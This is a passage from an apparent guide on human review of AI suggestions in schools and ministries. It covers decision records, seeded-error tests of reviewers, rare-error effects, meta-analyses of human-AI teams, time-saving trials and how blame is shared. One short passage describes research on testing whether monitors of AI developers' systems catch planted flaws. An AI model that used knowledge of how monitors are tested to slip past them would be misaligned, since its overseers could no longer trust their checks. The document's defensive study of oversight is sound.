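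Investigators can sometimes reconstruct AI use from account records. At Dartmouth College in the United States, a committee examined whether a senior administrator had failed to disclose AI help with his writing. It relied on records from his college Claude account, his correspondence and a college laptop rather than on AI-detection software. IBTimes UK's *Ivy League Official Who Warned Against AI Cheating Resigns* reports that he did not provide logs from his personal AI accounts. A department that wants to trace AI use later should therefore have officials work in its own accounts, though it still won't see what they do on private ones.

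An investigation also comes too late to help with the decision. The minister needs a short version of the decision record attached to the brief, and each manager who passes the brief on has to keep it there. Marking individual sentences would be of little use, since the official may have rewritten them all while keeping the chatbot's argument. For the traffic brief, the note could read:

> A chatbot suggested three of the four options. We listed the affected groups before using it and later added one that it proposed. Analysts checked the figures for the charge but do not know whether those figures apply to cities without a metro.

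A label saying "AI-assisted" would not give the minister this information, because it could mean that the chatbot corrected a comma or that it chose the options. The word "editing" in the South African officials' account is similarly vague, since it may or may not include work on the references. If a brief arrives with only a label, the minister can ask which options the official had listed before anyone used the chatbot.

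### How governments record advice they reject

Governments do not always make it easy to find out what happened to human advice either. Canada publishes basic details of briefing notes for ministers. The entry for the Privy Council Office's *Meeting with Google DeepMind* (2026) gives the title, date, addressee and action required ("For Information"), but not the note's contents. A note that asks for no decision may contain nothing to reject, but the same details for a recommendation would not show whether the minister followed it.

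South Africa's new expert panel has a more informative arrangement. The panel answers the minister's questions in writing, and its role is purely advisory. After the department finishes drafting, the panel must issue a final opinion on whether the documents accurately reflect its recommendations and whether any serious concerns remain, according to Mzekandaba. The experts can use this opinion to record that the minister rejected a recommendation, but he would still have to explain why.

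A chatbot won't object when a minister drops its recommendation, so the official has to record the rejection. The official only needs to note the rejected options and claims that could have changed the decision, with a reason for each, though officials who fear the record will be published may be reluctant to write even that much.

The department should ask human advisers for the same information. When the Australian government paid Deloitte for expert advice, Deloitte used a generative AI system to help produce the report. Before accepting such a report, officials can ask the consultants what an AI contributed, which parts of its output they rejected and who opened the sources. They can also ask the experts at the traffic roundtable, because an expert's proposal that matches the chatbot's shortlist may have come from another chatbot.

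## Testing whether the review works

A decision record shows what a reviewer changed, but not the errors they missed. To find out how many errors its reviewers miss, a school or department has to give them suggestions whose flaws it already knows.

### The four possible outcomes

A suggestion is either sound or flawed, and the reviewer either accepts it or rejects it. Suppose eight science teachers each review 25 AI-drafted comments on pupils' answers. The head of science has put a mistake into five of each teacher's comments, so 40 of the 200 are flawed. The results, which are invented, could look like this:

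| | Teacher accepted it | Teacher rejected or corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound comment (160) | Right advice accepted: 152 | Right advice rejected: 8 |
| Flawed comment (40) | Wrong advice accepted: 16 | Wrong advice rejected: 24 |

Three measures follow from the table:

- The catch rate is the share of flawed comments that teachers rejected or corrected, here 24 of 40, or 60%.
- The false rejection rate is the share of sound comments that they rejected, here 8 of 160, or 5%.
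- The share of justified objections is 24 of 32, or 75%.

The first two measures need to be read together, because a teacher who rejects every comment has a perfect catch rate. Overall accuracy is less useful. These teachers handled 88% of the comments correctly, but a teacher who accepted every comment unread would have scored 80%.

An edit counts as catching an error only if the edit removes it. For example, a teacher who shortens a comment but leaves in its false explanation has missed the error.

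### Why edit rates mislead

The edit rate alone doesn't show whether teachers catch faulty drafts, because a teacher who corrects every faulty draft can have the same rate as one who changes drafts at random. Schools may still be tempted to use it because software can count edits automatically.

A reviewer can also find an error without editing anything. The experts in *EduPanel* objected to many of the planted errors but rarely changed their own ratings, so a count of revisions would have missed most of the errors they noticed.

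Some regulators treat frequent disagreement as a sign of real oversight. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes guidance under which a decision counts as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. He objects that people often make decisions worse by overriding algorithms. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. Some studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Under a target for overrides, these decisions would count as successes.

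### Running a seeded-error test safely

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests. A checklist records whether reviewers have been trained and can stop the system. An empirical test measures how many wrong outputs they detect and override when they use the system. Checklists are cheaper, but a school can tick every box even if its reviewers miss most errors.

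A seeded-error test must not let a planted error reach a pupil or a minister. The following procedure keeps the test separate from real work:

1. A coordinator who will not be a reviewer copies old suggestions into a test account that can't send anything out. A school can use comments on invented pupils' work, and a ministry can use a brief on a decision it has already made.
2. The coordinator adds errors to some of the copies and lists them. A subject expert confirms that these errors are real and that the other copies are sound.
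3. The coordinator tells reviewers that tests will take place that term and how the school or ministry will use the results, but not which items contain errors.
4. Reviewers work with their usual time limits, sources and forms.
5. The coordinator sorts their decisions into the four outcomes and shows them the errors they missed.
6. The coordinator deletes every flawed copy on the list and checks that nobody has pasted the text into a live document.

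In the traffic brief, the coordinator could write that a charge cuts delays by 15–25% when the source's figure is for the number of cars, add an invented reference, and remove low-income commuters from the list of affected groups. A reviewer who finds only the invented reference has checked the sources but not the facts or the framing.

Every test should include errors of omission. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. Together they found 93, and the seven that none found were all omissions. People may do better or worse, but they too have nothing on the page to alert them to a missing fact. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence could have scored well. He also did not know whether the planted errors resembled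 those in real papers. A school can reduce this second problem by planting the kinds of errors its teachers have already found.

What reviewers hear before a test affects its result. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images of cells with help from an AI that gave wrong advice on one type of image. In the first phase, participants misjudged 13% of these images if they had read that the AI was "20% wrong", 20% if they had read that it was "80% correct", and 29% if they had received no information. A stern warning on the day of the test would therefore probably make the teachers look more careful than they usually are.

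The test should also take place after reviewers have used the AI for some time. Spatola recommends checking whether people can still detect failures after repeated exposure, since a test on the training day can't measure habits that form later. The test is worth repeating when the model or the staff change.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that when a system selects which suggestions a person sees, oversight depends partly on that selection. If a school's software sends a teacher only the doubtful comments, she can't catch an error in the rest. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) addresses the same problem at AI developers. It proposes planting flaws across all of the AI's activity and counting those that neither automated monitors nor people find. It adds that no one has published a comparable test of the people who work behind such monitors. A school can do the same by planting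 errors before the software sorts the comments.

A small test measures the catch rate only roughly. If teachers catch 60% of 40 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 75%. Each teacher saw only five errors, far too few to rank the teachers. The result is more useful for comparing two ways of reviewing, though the school may need to combine several rounds even for that.

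### Why rare errors are harder to notice

Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Most of the evidence comes from visual searches, such as looking for weapons in baggage scans. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

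Researchers explain this by distinguishing sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. The shift in criterion was 1.80 in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies.

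A teacher reviewing lesson plans may respond to rare errors the way luggage screeners do. After months of sound plans, she might still be able to recognise a wrong answer but assume that an odd-looking one is right.

Reviewers may also put in less effort as the AI improves. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people accepted more false detections from a simulated system as its overall accuracy rose, because they stopped checking its outputs carefully.

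A second opinion may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students did no better because most of the students made the same kind of mistake.

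Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. They mixed images with known answers into the work and told people whether they had judged those images correctly. When half of the known images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images but raised more false alarms.

A school could use practice sets with many errors to keep teachers alert, but such sets are likely to overstate the share of errors teachers catch in ordinary work. The science test has this weakness because 20% of its comments were flawed. If the real error rate is 1%, the department would need 4,000 comments to include 40 errors. Few departments could do this without pooling their tests with other schools, and those that can't should treat a measured catch rate like the science test's 60% as probably too high.

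### When review adds more errors than it removes

A low catch rate does not by itself make review harmful. Harm comes from replacing sound suggestions with flawed ones, which a formula can take into account. Let:

- p be the share of suggestions that are flawed
- h be the share of flaws that the reviewer catches
- f be the share of sound suggestions that the reviewer wrongly rejects
- r be the share of the reviewer's replacements that are flawed.

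The reviewer misses p(1 − h) of the flaws. She replaces the ph that she catches and the (1 − p)f that she wrongly rejects, and a share r of these replacements is flawed. This gives:

flawed share after review = p(1 − h) + [ph + (1 − p)f]r

The table compares two invented cases. In both, the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound suggestions, and 10% of her replacements are flawed. She catches 60% of flawed suggestions when they are common and 30% when they are rare.

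| | Flaws are common | Flaws are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed before review | 10% | 1% |
| Flaws she misses | 4% | 0.7% |
| Flaws in her replacements | 1.05% | 0.525% |
| Flawed after review | 5.05% | 1.225% |

Review roughly halves the flaws in the first case and increases them in the second. Out of 10,000 suggestions in the second case, 100 are flawed. The reviewer catches 30 of them but also rejects 495 sound suggestions, and about 52 of her 525 replacements are flawed.

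Review helps if the flawed share afterwards is smaller than p. Subtracting p from both sides of that inequality and rearranging gives the condition:

ph(1 − r) > (1 − p)fr

The left side is the share of suggestions that the reviewer repairs, and the right side is the share she spoils. In the first case, the reviewer repairs 5.4% and spoils 0.45%. In the second, the reviewer repairs 0.27% and spoils 0.495%. At the second reviewer's rates, review helps only if more than about 1.8% of the suggestions are flawed.

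If only 2% of her replacements were flawed, the flawed share in the second case would fall to about 0.8%. A teacher could achieve this by having a colleague check her rewritten answers, or by using last year's tested question instead of writing a new one.

The formula counts every flaw equally, although a misprint does less harm than a wrong rule about fractions. A department could calculate it separately for serious flaws. The formula also leaves out improvements to suggestions that were already sound, such as adding an example that suits the class.

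*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) reports a simulation of food-aid payments in the United States. Reviewing only the cases that an AI flagged brought 17 jurisdictions to the study's target if reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors flagged, and 21 if they corrected all of them. An agency that has never tested its reviewers does not know which result to expect.

### Comparing the team with the person and the AI alone

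Testing whether review improves the AI's suggestions is different from testing whether teachers do better with an AI than without one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines both comparisons using 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

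People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The outcome depended on which of the two was better at the task. The researchers illustrate this with two tasks from a single study:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

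Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the cases of a teacher who knows fractions well and an official who knows little about traffic.

The human-AI combination showed a performance loss on tasks with a fixed set of options and a small gain, which was not statistically significant, on tasks that involved creating something. Drafting a lesson looks more like creating something, and approving a placement looks more like choosing from fixed options.

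This research mostly concerned older kinds of AI, and later papers qualify its findings. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that there was no overall loss when the analysis included only studies from 2022–23. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same papers and found tentative evidence of better results in studies where participants learned how their decisions had turned out.

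In October 2026 the original team published a new analysis, limited to generative AI, that combined 1,955 results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Results were better when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to try having the AI draft the questions while the teacher works out the answers.

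The second comparison uses only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents also did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

A school can make the same comparison without risk to pupils. Teachers write some comments without AI and review AI drafts of others, while a colleague scores the unreviewed AI drafts without sending them. The drafts need to be real because planted errors would make the AI look worse than it is.

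### Green's case for proof before use

Green argues that governments should not rely on human oversight until they have evidence that it works. He examined 41 policies and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and found two flaws in these policies.

Policies that require people to oversee algorithms have two flaws. First, most research suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies require. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Second, if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame to the person using it.

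Green wants agencies to bear the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. The experiments would start with members of the public and continue with the staff who would use the algorithm. The public would then review the agency's report, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. It would also have to monitor the oversight after adopting the algorithm.

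In the newer evidence, people with AI do better on average than people alone, which supports part of what Green asks agencies to show. This doesn't show that people catch the AI's errors, because a reviewer who copies a good system also improves her average.

A more serious objection is that such experiments need time and specialist skills. Langer and colleagues warn of this, and also that the results may not carry over to another setting. A village school can't run one for every tool. A ministry or school district could test a tool once with teachers from several schools and leave each school to run a short test of its own. Green's demand also applies only to high-stakes uses, so it would not cover a worksheet but could cover moving a pupil to a lower maths set.

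### What error rates do not measure

People may want a human to decide even when this does not reduce errors. Suppose an AI alone makes 4 mistakes in 100 maths placements, and a teacher who reviews its suggestions makes 5. The school might still prefer the teacher, because a parent can tell her that a pupil was ill on the day of the test, ask for her reasons, and complain to the head if those reasons are poor.

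Green acknowledges that public agencies owe their legitimacy partly to their expertise and to their freedom to respond to individual circumstances, and that automated decisions often leave people without notice or a real chance to object. The 2024 meta-analysis also accepts that it can make sense to compare people using AI with people working alone, without also comparing them with AI alone, where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

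A reviewer provides legitimacy only if she makes the decision herself. Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief and the companies behind the software had chosen to put the system into use, but they blamed the investigators. A teacher who has ten seconds per placement would be in a similar position. Parents could blame her even though no one had considered their child's case.

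A school can check whether the review works separately from checking for errors. The head could pick ten placements that a teacher accepted and ask her to explain each in her own words, and could also look for cases where information from a parent changed the result. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who has to justify an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action.

If the teacher's involvement leads to one extra mistake in 100 placements, the school should tell parents and governors. They may think the extra mistake is worth accepting to have someone who listens and answers for the decision, but they can't judge that unless the school has measured the difference.

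## Budgeting the time that review takes

Even an effective review has to fit into the working week. Many schools and departments adopt AI to save time, and careful checking can use up the time they save. Sparks (2026), in *How These Schools Doubled Teacher Planning Time*, reports that American teachers get about 4.5 hours a week in school for planning, and that paperwork and interruptions take up some of that time.

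### Forty minutes to adapt one assignment

Walkington, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?*, timed seven American teachers who used ChatGPT to adapt seventh-grade maths problems to their pupils' interests. The teachers asked the chatbot to rewrite problems on topics such as percentages around, for example, food or sport, and corrected the results with further prompts. Their pupils later solved the problems as classwork or homework.

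The teachers produced 143 problems, averaging 3.9 prompts and 246 seconds each. At that rate, one alternative version of a ten-problem assignment takes about 40 minutes. The researchers had hoped for four versions, each built around a different interest. These would have taken about 2 hours and 44 minutes per assignment, or 60% of an average American teacher's weekly planning time. Once the sessions began, the researchers saw that this was unworkable, and the teachers made one or two versions instead.

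After their opening requests, the teachers sent 415 more prompts. In many of these, they swapped in a brand, game or celebrity that pupils would recognise, which is closer to tailoring than to checking. In others, they corrected unrealistic details, such as half a coin, a driver who broke the speed limit and a shopping list that included curtain rods. They also asked for shorter sentences and changes to the mathematics. Fewer than ten prompts dealt with content that seemed inappropriate or biased, such as a problem that tracked a person's weight. The 246 seconds cover all of this work, so the study has no separate figure for review.

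Pupils rated about a third of the problems for interest, and the ratings seemed to peak for problems made with three to five prompts. Problems made with fewer prompts may still have had faults, and a long exchange may have been a sign that the problem did not suit the topic. Harder problems may also have needed more prompts and interested pupils less. Each prompt took about a minute, so a teacher could try stopping after the fifth and adapting the problem by hand.

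Seven teachers are too few to show how long this work takes in general. Their averages ranged from 2.0 to 5.5 minutes per problem, so a ten-problem assignment could take from 20 to 55 minutes. They were paid volunteers who taught the same year group from the same curriculum, with two hours of training and little previous experience with AI. They explained their choices to two researchers as they worked, which probably slowed them down. The researchers had no times for 19 of the problems. The model was GPT-4o, and newer ones may need fewer corrections. The study had no comparison group adapting problems by hand, so it can't show whether ChatGPT saved time.

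### What the school trials measured

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), an English charity that funds research in schools, has published two larger trials that did include a comparison group. The first, from 2024, involved science teachers in 68 schools. Its report, *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, found that teachers who used ChatGPT with a guide spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing lessons and resources, 31% less than the 81.5 minutes spent by teachers who had agreed to avoid generative AI. A panel that did not know which resources came from ChatGPT found no apparent difference in quality.

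These times are self-reported. Poet and Aston explain in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that teachers entered their preparation time in an online diary each week. A carefully kept diary would include the time spent checking ChatGPT's lessons, since that is part of preparation, but the total doesn't show how long the checking took. NFER, the evaluator, reports in a summary that only about half of the teachers found ChatGPT's output easy to review.

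The Education Endowment Foundation published its second trial in October 2026. The trial tested Aila, a lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a public body that provides teaching materials. The foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* describes a trial with 464 teachers in 108 primary schools. Over ten weeks in autumn 2025, teachers with Aila spent about 2.5 hours a week on preparation, and the others spent 3.3 hours, about 49 minutes more. The comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial does not measure the effect of AI as a whole.

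The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF)'s *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend planning lessons?* reports that teachers used Aila for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, which makes the size of the saving puzzling. If the whole saving came from those lessons, they would have taken up at least a quarter of all preparation time without Aila. That is possible, because Aila mainly plans lessons from scratch, which takes longer than adapting old ones. But teachers also knew which group they were in when they filled in their diaries, and this may have affected their answers. The result is supported by the fact that teachers who used Aila more saved more time, and the EEF rated the finding highly for reliability.

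Many teachers adapted Aila's output before using it, but the results again don't report review time separately. Booth's *Meet Aila, Oak Academy’s new AI assistant* reports Oak's early estimate, based on research with about 60 teachers, that Aila saved three and a half hours a week. The trial shows that this was optimistic, because its comparison group spent less time than that on all of its preparation.

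### What the government trials measured

Evaluations of AI assistants for officials rely even more on users' own reports. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers 20,000 British government employees who tried Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but the trial had no formal comparison group.

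The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) added a comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without, and adjusted for differences such as grade, job and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved staff 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Most participants had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and nobody had asked about their working time before the trial began. Neither this daily average nor the earlier one separates drafting from checking. An Australian government trial also relied on impressions. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Productivity* reports that 69% of respondents agreed that Copilot made them faster.

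The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) tried to count wasted time as well as time saved. For one week, 300 staff recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators counted the time as lost if staff did not use the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot. Suppose an official spends half an hour making a chart with Copilot that would otherwise have taken her two hours. She saves an hour and a half if she uses the chart, and loses half an hour if she throws it away.

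This adjustment cut the average time saved on a brainstorming task from 2.1 hours to 0.5. The average time saved on drafting a document fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3, because staff used most of the drafts for work they would have done anyway.

The department also asked staff how much time they spent checking compared with doing the same task without Copilot. Staff reported less checking for 51% of emails and more for 30% of slide presentations. They did not give minutes, so their answers don't show how much of the time saved went on review. Less checking may also mean that staff checked less carefully.

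The evaluators then timed six people doing a few tasks with Copilot and five doing them without it. They scored accuracy separately from time, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12.6 | 41.6 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7.5 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10.8 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
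| Analysing data in Excel | 25.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

People with Copilot finished their slides almost eight minutes sooner, but the slides were much less accurate. Someone would have to correct them, and the table doesn't include that time. The summaries look like a real gain, although with so few participants, differences in skill could explain any of these results. The department found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, but it had collected little data on the question.

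### When review uses up the saving

A school can work out how much time it can spend on review before AI stops saving time. Suppose a lesson takes 50 minutes to write by hand. With AI, the teacher spends 5 minutes on the prompt and 15 on review. One lesson in five is so poor that she has to rewrite it by hand, which adds an average of 10 minutes per lesson. Each lesson therefore takes 30 minutes on average, which saves her 20.

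If she and a colleague instead debate each lesson for 20 minutes, they use 40 minutes of staff time, and the school loses 5 minutes per lesson.

| Minutes per lesson | By hand | AI with review | AI with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing or prompting | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Review or debate | 0 | 15 | 40 |
| Rewriting, on average | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 55 |

The same calculation works for other tasks. Let w be the time to write something by hand, p the time to prompt the AI, r the time to review the result, and q the share of results that someone has to rewrite from the beginning. Then:

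time saved = w − p − r − qw

Setting the saving to zero gives the longest review that still breaks even:

r = (1 − q)w − p

For the lesson, the time left for review is 0.8 × 50 − 5, or 35 minutes. If half of the lessons needed rewriting, it would fall to 20 minutes. A quiz that takes only 10 minutes to write, with the same prompting time and one quiz in five rewritten, would leave 3 minutes. Short tasks therefore leave little time for review, even though they seem the easiest to hand to a chatbot.

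The example assumes that nobody reviews the hand-written lesson. If a colleague would have checked that too, AI compares more favourably. The calculation also leaves out quality, so it can't show whether a debate is worthwhile. Losing 5 minutes on every ordinary lesson isn't worthwhile, but an hour of debate is if it prevents a mistake in how a school groups 180 pupils for maths.

A department can replace the invented numbers with its own by timing ten lessons written with AI and ten written without it. Teachers should record the time spent on prompting, review and rewriting separately, and include the time of any colleague who helps. The two groups of lessons should be similar, because teachers may otherwise use AI for the topics they find hardest.

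### Ways to spend less time on review

Teachers who use the same lesson can review it once and share the result, as the curators in Karnataka did on a larger scale. If five teachers each write the lesson in the example by hand, they spend 250 minutes in total. If one prepares it with AI and a debate, and the other four each spend 10 minutes checking that it suits their class, the total is 95 minutes. The saving comes from sharing, since one hand-written lesson with the same four checks would take 90 minutes.

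If a reviewer misses an error in a shared lesson, it reaches all five classes. A poster by NFER encourages teachers to share prompts that worked well, but the same prompt can produce a different, unreviewed lesson the next day, so teachers also need to share the reviewed lesson itself. Starting from existing material can also help. The Oak National Academy's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)* explains that Aila finds similar lessons in Oak's collection and shows them to the teacher. She can then concentrate on what the AI changed, though even a small change can spoil a sound lesson, for instance by removing an example that a later question depends on.

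For low-stakes items, the reviewer can check a sample. A teacher with 60 AI-written vocabulary questions for a practice quiz might read 15 at random, at a minute each, and read the rest only if she finds a mistake. If there are no mistakes, she saves 45 minutes. If three questions are wrong, there is a 41% chance that her sample includes none of them and all three reach her pupils. If her sample does include one, she should notice it and then read the other 45. Sampling therefore saves the most time when the AI makes few mistakes, which she can't know until she has checked enough of its work.

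She can also look first where faults are most likely. Based on the corrections that Walkington and colleagues recorded, she might start with the numbers, prices and everyday details when a chatbot rewrites a maths problem. If a 5-minute check against a list of likely faults replaced the 15-minute review in the example, she would save another 10 minutes per lesson. But she might overlook faults that aren't on the list, such as a missing step in an explanation. If one lesson in three needed half an hour of reteaching as a result, the extra saving would disappear. Reading an occasional plan in full would help her find faults to add to the list.

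Asking for shorter output reduces the amount to read and may reduce editing, since the Tutoria teachers mostly shortened the comments they changed. But the AI may leave out an assumption or exception that the reviewer needs. Shorter text also isn't always quicker to check. An official can read a half-page summary of a 40-page report in two minutes, but she has to open the report to find out whether the summary omits an important finding. It is safer to cut repetition and introductions than sources, worked answers or stated assumptions.

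Whichever method a school chooses, it has to reserve time for the remaining review. Officials in the business department's pilot said they spent the time they saved on strategic work, training or a lunchtime walk, and managers who expected them to use it for checking would have needed to arrange that in advance. Schools can also create more planning time. Sparks describes four American schools that doubled it without cutting teaching time for pupils, partly through co-teaching and timetable changes. A head who has to find 15 minutes to review each AI-drafted lesson could start by counting how many each teacher uses in a week, since four lessons would take an hour to review.

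## Overcoming the other barriers: responsibility, skill, trust and disclosure

A teacher with 15 free minutes may still not question a chatbot's advice. She may expect more trouble for rejecting the advice than for following it, or know too little about the topic to judge it. She may also avoid asking a colleague for help because she doesn't want anyone to know she used AI. An official also worries that a journalist could one day read her prompts.

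### Blame for systems the reviewer does not control

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. A teacher with only ten seconds to check each maths placement would be in this position.

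In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people assign blame in this way. In four experiments, about 1,800 participants considered a bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI, and the story didn't show which member had caused the mistake. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the person 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI, even when they imagined being that person. The researchers attribute this to people thinking that an AI has less freedom to act differently.

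All four experiments used imaginary bank loans, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance. A teammate also differs from an adviser. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people punished decision-makers who had followed selfish advice from an AI as much as those who had followed it from a person. They held the AI only about two points less responsible than the human adviser. In other experiments, with scenarios from courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, AI advice reduced the perceived responsibility of a biased decision-maker about as much as human advice did. Reviewers may therefore escape some blame by pointing to a chatbot's advice, but probably no more than they would by pointing to a colleague's.

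*Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment in which 274 people supervised a simulated drone, argues that supervisors need enough knowledge and influence to be morally responsible for the outcome. A school could apply this by dividing responsibility according to control. The teacher would answer for accepting or rejecting a suggestion, the head would answer for how much time the teacher had to check it, and whoever bought the tool would answer for its known faults. This is sensible, but none of these experiments tested it.

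### Overriding good advice and following bad advice

An official who rejects a correct suggestion leaves evidence against herself, because anyone can see that the AI was right, but if she follows a wrong one, she can say she relied on the system. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people judge rejecting a correct suggestion more harshly than following a wrong one.

The clearest evidence that they do comes from medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and only the information about the AI changed between versions of the case.

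| What jurors read about the AI | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

Research on a public official gave a different result. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked more than 2,700 Americans about a judge who released a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. Respondents blamed the judge about 9 points more on a 100-point scale if an algorithm had recommended release, and about 6 points more if it had recommended jail, than if the judge had no advice. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, and a third sample showed no significant effect of either recommendation.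 Some respondents seemed to think that a judge who agreed with the algorithm had failed to use his own judgement.

Officials may act on the blame they expect, whether or not they would receive it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges already received a predicted risk level for each defendant. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to require money for release if the risk was low or moderate. The recommendation itself increased decisions not to require money by 30–40% in borderline cases. These decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, although the risk level gave judges no new information about them.

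Albright's explanation is that when a judge follows a recommendation and makes a mistake, the recommendation's designers share the blame. She did not measure blame directly, so the judges may have had other reasons, such as saving effort.

According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing the public scrutiny of re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial hardly changed. A school head who threatens teachers with consequences for any mistake might similarly get more agreement with the AI but not better decisions.

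### Protecting reasoned overrides

A department could promise not to punish anyone for overriding an AI, but this would also protect careless overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. A teacher correcting an answer key can also be wrong, though she has firmer grounds than a judge predicting what a defendant will do.

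The protection should therefore cover overrides for which the reviewer wrote down, at the time, a reason that someone else can check. Suppose the official rejects the one-way street because the diverted cars would pass a nursery that the chatbot had no information about. If collisions on the original street later rise, her manager should ask whether her reason was good given what she knew when she decided. The same rule should apply to an official who accepted the scheme.

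Evidence that a record of independent judgement reduces blame again comes from medicine. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors and the same brain scan. Nearly 75% faulted the radiologist if he read the scan once, after the AI had correctly flagged it, compared with 53% if he had also read it beforehand. Jurors blamed him less for the same mistake, even though the extra reading made no difference to the patient.

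A dated record of an official's first view might protect the official in a similar way. The results on error rates also suggest that a school should tell parents how often its AI is wrong, if it has measured this. Without such protection, reviewers may agree with an AI just to be safe. The radiology researchers warn that patients then undergo unnecessary scans. Similarly, a school could give a pupil extra tests only because nobody dared to dismiss an AI's warning.

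### Using AI where it is hardest to judge

A chatbot is especially useful to people who know little about a topic, but they are also the least able to spot its mistakes. For *Relief or displacement?*, Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 teachers in a large American school district. A media teacher said AI sometimes filled gaps for him, especially when he took on new classes and had to learn quickly. EdTech Hub, which works on education technology in low- and middle-income countries, describes an assistant in Rwanda whose designers expected teachers to use it for lesson planning. Teachers mostly used it for help with English, including practising pronunciation before pupils arrived.

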